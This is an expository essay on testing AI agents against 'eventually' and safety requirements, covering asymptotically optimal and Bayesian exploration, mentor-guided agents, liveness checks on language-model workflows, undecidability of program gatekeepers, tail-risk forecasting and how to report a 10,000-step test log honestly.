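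The guarantee is much more demanding, because it has to hold in every computable environment. It is absurd to suppose that the 41st deletion in a file system brings maximal reward forever, but the proof works only because the agent is guaranteed to do well even in an environment where it does. An agent without this guarantee can stop at 40 deletions, or make none, without contradiction.

Most practical agents, including those with simple exploration schedules, have no such guarantee. An agent that explores with probability 0.5/t at step t may never discover a feature of its environment that appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the probabilities of exploring at those steps add up to only 1. Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to explain why their agents need more elaborate schedules. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether a given commercial agent will delete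 files.

Agents outside the theorem may still take every action for other reasons. The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes that the agent tries every action infinitely often, and researchers usually make this harmless by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. For the file-handling agent, that second assumption is reasonable while every file has a backup, but false once the agent can delete the last copy. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) complain that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or not, that an agent can recover from any error. Leike does not make that assumption and reaches the same dilemma, which he states in a sentence he credits to Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

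### An agent that decides to stop

One reply is to give up asymptotic optimality and use a Bayesian agent. Such an agent assigns a probability to each possible environment, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and picks the policy with the highest expected value. Cohen and colleagues work through an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to "forever" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, …, so it assigns a probability of 1/4 to action 1 giving 1 from the start. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

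If the agent never tries action 1, its value is 0.5. If it tries once at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of a value of 1. Otherwise it loses one reward and then earns 1/2 at every step, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The total is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

so trying once is better than never trying.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every i up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. Another try at any later step would be worth at most

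102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. By the same calculation, any failed try from step 8 onward is already its last.

If action 1 starts giving reward at step 101, the agent will miss half of the available reward forever. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it isn't, because at some point it expects to lose more reward by exploring further than it would gain. He called this the "good enough effect". The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal.

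An agent that eventually stops trying an action may still do harm before it stops. In the example, the agent first tries action 1 early. Suppose it also believed there was a chance q that trying action 1 even once would reduce all its rewards to zero. A single try at step 0 would then be worth (1 − q) × 0.5875, which is still better than never trying unless q is above about 15%.

AIXI's behavior depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. Leike shows that a bad prior can make AIXI stick to any computable policy, as long as that policy keeps yielding some minimum reward. In a task that rewards correct predictions of bits, AIXI could keep getting only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

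Researchers have tried to make agents depend less on a single prior. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that picks the action with the best worst-case outcome, without assigning a probability to the world being risky. This caution gave it substantially higher regret than the ordinary agents when the world was relatively safe.

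### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent can also leave exploration to someone else. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose its action. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, the more likely it is to defer. Because it starts with only a finite amount to learn, the probability that it defers approaches zero. In the limit, its value is at least as high as the mentor's.

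They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points at every step after an agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of its steps. Only its exploration is safe, though. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may generalize badly and still walk into a trap.

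Vanessa Kosoy's earlier design is stricter. Its agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. This rule requires an environment with finitely many states.

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states by letting the agent apply what it learns in one state to similar states. The agent asks the mentor for help when a state is unlike any it has seen. Regret is the difference between the mentor's expected total reward and the agent's. Over T steps, both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T, so their per-step averages approach zero even though some errors are irreversible.

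The guarantee may remain weak for a long time. If a state has n dimensions, the bound on regret after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten, although the agent may do better than the bound.

### Which lesson to draw

Cohen announced the result on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, in a post titled *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*. He concluded that exploration isn't safe and that a person or some other trusted party should do it for the agent.

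Wei Dai asked why the lesson wasn't simply to prefer Bayesian optimality. Cohen replied that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, so Bayes-optimality implies little about how much an agent will explore. He thought a Bayesian agent would balance learning against safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily well. A mentor could steer it toward situations where learning and safety conflict less.

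Another commenter objected that he could act well without the exhaustive exploration in the paper, because he knew the laws of physics wouldn't change tomorrow. Cohen answered that the commenter was only "pretty sure" of this, and that an agent facing more realistic kinds of uncertainty must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, agreed that an agent needs a mentor if it must never make a serious mistake. But he thought some exploration could be safe. When he tries a new food, he doesn't know whether he will like it, but he is confident that it won't poison him.

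I think Shah's example offers the most useful lesson for a tester. He explores only what he already has reason to consider safe. An agent that has to do well in every computable environment can't have such a reason, but a developer who knows what the delete command does can supply one.

### Covering only the permitted actions

The developer can therefore replace "the agent eventually takes every action" with a narrower requirement. Let P be a set of permitted actions, here read, write and ask. The agent must meet two conditions:

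- It never takes an action outside P.
- It takes each action in P within the first k steps.

These two requirements are compatible, unlike "takes every action" and "never deletes". An agent that cycles through read, write and ask satisfies both if k is at least 3.

Both conditions and their combination are safety properties, so a finite run can refute any of them. The log "read, delete" refutes the ban, and the log "read, write, read, write, read" refutes the deadline when k = 5.

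But the agent cannot learn about anything outside P. If P excludes deleting old files, the agent will never find out whether that is sometimes the best action, much like the Bayesian agent that stopped too early. The developer also has to choose P well. If P includes "write" and the agent can use it to overwrite the user's only backup, the agent can destroy that backup while meeting both conditions. P may need to depend on the state, as it does in Kosoy's design, where the mentor's actions determine what the agent may do.

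The tester can use the log of 10,000 steps to confirm that the agent met the deadline for k = 10,000, but not that it will never break the ban on deleting files. The developer can establish that from the code by removing the agent's ability to delete files and checking that nothing can restore it. The test then only has to check the deadline, which takes k steps.

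## Testing language-model agents against "eventually" requirements

Even if a developer bans deletion, someone still has to check that the agent does its permitted work, and people often state that requirement without a deadline. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, wrote 30 requirements for systems in which a language model splits a user's request into subtasks and passes them to other agents and tools. Half of the 30 contain an "eventually". The first is that every user prompt eventually gets a response:

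AG(request → AF response).

AG means "at every step of every run", and AF means "eventually, on every run from here". AG AF p therefore means that at every step of every run, p will eventually happen. No finite run can refute or confirm this, just as no finite run can refute or confirm "every request is eventually granted".

Allegrini and colleagues state these requirements but report no proof, no model checking (a search through all the states of a model) and no test of a running system. They leave deriving models from an agent's code, and checking those models, to future work. Such a check could find real problems. For example, they require every subtask to end eventually as completed, canceled or in error. But their model allows a failed subtask to be retried and fail again, which can go on forever if the retry policy always permits another attempt. The requirement therefore needs a limit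 on retries, which is a kind of deadline.

Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) did check their requirements in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, but for robots rather than language-model agents. Their *supervisors* are controllers that choose which robot function to start next, such as moving or grabbing, and react when one fails. The main requirement is that the supervisor reaches its goal, and the researchers checked this in three ways.

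The first was a proof. A program built each supervisor to provably meet the requirement whenever its surroundings satisfy certain assumptions. In one version, the assumption was roughly that a function the supervisor still needs will eventually succeed. If the supervisor never tried to move again after a failed move, no move could succeed, so the assumption was false and the supervisor could satisfy the proven guarantee without meeting the requirement.

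The second check was an audit that searched each supervisor's graph of states for regions with no path to the goal. In a simulated delivery task, it found such regions in all 44 trials of that version. In one, the robot kept trying to put things down and never moved again. A finite run that enters such a region refutes "eventually reaches the goal" relative to that supervisor. The audit could find these runs because it had a complete map of each supervisor, and even the largest had only 677 states.

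Conner and colleagues recommend a different version, which passed the audit, but its proof guarantees the goal only if the robot's functions fail finitely many times.

Finally, they forced failures in simulation, and the supervisor responded as specified in the audited graph. They also flew a quadcopter, which completed its mission in normal flights and followed the planned failure branch when position tracking dropped out. The proof assumes that every function eventually reports success or failure. On the robot, a timeout ensures this by reporting a failure when a function takes too long.

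### Cut-offs and resets

Testers of language-model agents rarely have such a map, so they run the agent in episodes. An episode ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a limit on steps, tokens or cost.

Suppose the file-handling agent reaches its token limit before it has answered its user. Under that limit the agent has failed, because only empty steps can follow, although it might have answered at the next step if there had been no limit. Testers are right to count the episode as a failure if customers will use the agent with the same limit. Otherwise, they have learned only that the agent missed a deadline.

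The deadline may also differ between agents. A limit of 100,000 tokens gives 200 steps to an agent that uses 500 tokens per step, but only 20 steps to one that uses 5,000.

Testers usually reset the agent between episodes. A hundred episodes of 100 steps contain as many steps as one run of 10,000, but they can miss behavior that appears only late in a run. If the agent deletes files only when the disk is full, and it takes 2,000 writes to fill the disk, no 100-step episode will show a deletion.

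Short episodes can also lead a tester to badly overestimate how often an agent will delete files when it runs for months without a reset. The earlier agent that explores with probability 0.5/n at visit n has a 29% chance of deleting nothing in one run of 10,000 steps. If those steps are split into 100 episodes of 100 steps, and each reset also erases the agent's count of visits, the chance of no deletion is 52% in each episode and about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ across all 100.

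Language-model agents act by writing text, and no test can cover every text. Testers therefore group texts by their effects, and they can misclassify them. An agent can destroy a file with a delete command, with a script it wrote 50 steps earlier, or by overwriting the file with an empty one. A tester who searches the log only for delete commands may wrongly conclude that the agent deleted nothing even in the 10,000 steps logged.

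### A workflow that never finished

In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separately measured whether a coding agent's workflow finished and whether its code was correct. LoopSkill is a control layer that keeps an official record of each task's progress. Only one program can update the record, and it rejects any update whose evidence doesn't match the current task, files and report. A program that rejected every update would meet this safety requirement, so the researchers also require that a legitimate task eventually reach an accepted result and, after review, a final sign-off.

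Researchers tried each of 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from GitHub, with three setups. Each run had a limit of 1,800 seconds. They then used hidden tests to score the code, except in two runs that could not be scored.

| Setup | Correct code | Workflow finished |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 | not measured |
| Coding agent and reviewer | 11 of 19 | not measured |
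| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

LoopSkill produced correct code seven times, but no workflow reached the final sign-off.

The comparison between setups is weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues had planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing interim results, so they call it exploratory. The difference between LoopSkill and the setup with a reviewer amounts to four tasks. The resets were also incomplete, because each run started from a fresh copy of the code but the platform's memory stayed on. One run was not scored because that memory had exposed an earlier solution to the agent.

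The paper defines liveness with "eventually", but it measures whether a workflow finishes within 1,800 seconds. If the 19 runs were independent, they are enough to reject, at the 5% significance level, the claim that a workflow has at least a 15% chance of finishing in that time.

More time might not have helped the workflows that failed. Eight failed because a report didn't match the agent's files or the required format, six because of problems setting up or identifying the task, three because nobody could confirm what had happened to a message, and two because an agent broke a rule. Several had used all their permitted repair attempts. If a workflow can't resume after its attempts run out, its finite run refutes "eventually finishes" relative to the system, however much time is left. Zhao and colleagues blame much of this on making the language model copy exact identifiers, and they want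 ordinary software to do the copying instead.

### An error that a longer test doesn't remove

Some errors remain however far the time limit is raised. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. A program must never perform a forbidden operation, must publish the same output for either of a secret's two possible values, and must eventually answer every request.

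The gatekeeper can read the code, so it has more information than a tester who has only a log. Even so, Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm all the programs that answer every request and no others. The same is true of the programs that leave some request unanswered. Both proofs rely on a consequence of Turing's work on the halting problem, which is that any procedure that confirms every computation that runs forever also confirms some that stop.

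Take any computation C and consider two programs:

- The first ignores the request, runs C, and answers once C stops. It leaves requests unanswered exactly when C runs forever.
- The second, given request number n, runs C for n steps. If C has stopped by then, the program loops forever, and otherwise it answers. It answers every request exactly when C runs forever.

A procedure that could confirm every program of either kind could therefore also confirm that C runs forever, and no procedure can do that for every C that runs forever. The gatekeeper can still judge many programs, such as one that answers immediately and stops.

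With a time limit, all three requirements become decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. Otherwise, a program could run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs with limits of up to 4,096 steps. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30% of those that performed the forbidden operation, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length.

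The test wrongly rejected 5,433 programs that reveal nothing about the secret when the limit was 1,024 steps, and 5,434 when it was 4,096.

All of these programs publish the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds. Suppose a program publishes a 7 every two steps if the secret is 0, and every three steps if it is 1. After 1,024 steps the two outputs contain 512 and 341 sevens, and after 4,096 steps they contain 2,048 and 1,365. The test reports a leak because the outputs have different lengths, although both runs publish sevens forever.

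A test could instead compare only the positions that both runs have reached. This would clear the harmless programs, but it would also clear a program that reveals the secret by publishing a 7 for one value of it and never publishing anything for the other. To tell these cases apart, the tester would have to know whether the slower run will eventually publish what the faster one already has.

The programs were random, so these error rates don't apply to real agents. But any test that compares unfinished outputs can go wrong for the same reason.

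### From a test sample to deployment

Some rare behaviors would show up in a longer test, but running a billion test queries is impractical, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a smaller set. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. They then fit an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest values in a sample, and use it to forecast the highest probability among the many more queries that arrive after release.

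*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach. Call the probability of a harmful response to a query its risk, and let F(τ) be the share of queries whose risk is at most τ. If queries arrive independently, the chance that at least one of n queries has a risk above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one query in 10,000 is that risky, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including one, while 100,000 queries after release will almost certainly include one.

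The paper tests this on 7,725 queries, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. Estimates from 30% of the queries reliably predicted the risk in the other 70%. This is encouraging, but the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and extrapolating from a test to a billion queries is a far larger step.

Both methods assume that queries after release resemble those in the test, which Jones and colleagues hope is true for many kinds of risk. An extreme-value forecast also requires that the sample reach far enough into the tail to show its shape, and that the tail keep that shape beyond the sample.

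The second assumption matters most when no test query exceeds τ. Suppose that 2,300 independent test queries all have a risk below τ. The observed share F(τ) is then 1, and the formula predicts that no query will ever exceed τ. But at the usual 5% level, the sample is consistent with any share of queries up to 0.13% exceeding τ. Only an assumption about the tail can narrow this range. If an unusual phrase that appears in one query in ten million makes the agent delete files, a curve fitted to ordinary queries is unlikely to predict it.

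Jones and colleagues suggest checking how well the distribution fits, adding estimates of uncertainty, and updating the forecasts after release. Testers can also search for prompts that trigger the behavior. A successful search shows that the agent can delete a file, but not how soon an ordinary user will make it do so.

Even a perfect forecast would cover only a stated number of queries, so it would give the probability that the agent takes an action within that number, not whether the agent will eventually take it.

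### One log, two reports

Suppose the tester now has to write up the log of 10,000 steps without a deletion. A careless report might read:

> We tested the agent for 10,000 steps and it never deleted a file. The claim that it will eventually take every action is therefore false.

The second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The log does support this report:

> We ran the agent once for 10,000 steps, a length we chose in advance. The agent started with no memory of earlier runs and had permission to delete files throughout. A script played the user, and the disk never filled up. We compared the disk before and after every step and found no deletions. If our run was a fair sample of the runs the agent could produce, we can reject, with a 5% risk of error, the claim that an agent started under these conditions has at least a 95% chance of deleting a file within 10,000 steps. If every step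 also has the same chance of a deletion, independently of the others, we can say with 95% confidence that this chance is below 0.03%, and that the next 100 steps have less than a 3% chance of containing a deletion. We have not tested this second assumption, which would be wrong if, for example, the agent deletes files when the disk is full. We don't know whether the agent will eventually delete a file.

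A customer can use the second report, although it sounds much less impressive. If they can accept at most a 1% chance of a deletion per 10,000-step run, they can see that one run is far too few. Without the assumption about steps, the tester would need 299 fresh runs of that length with no deletions.
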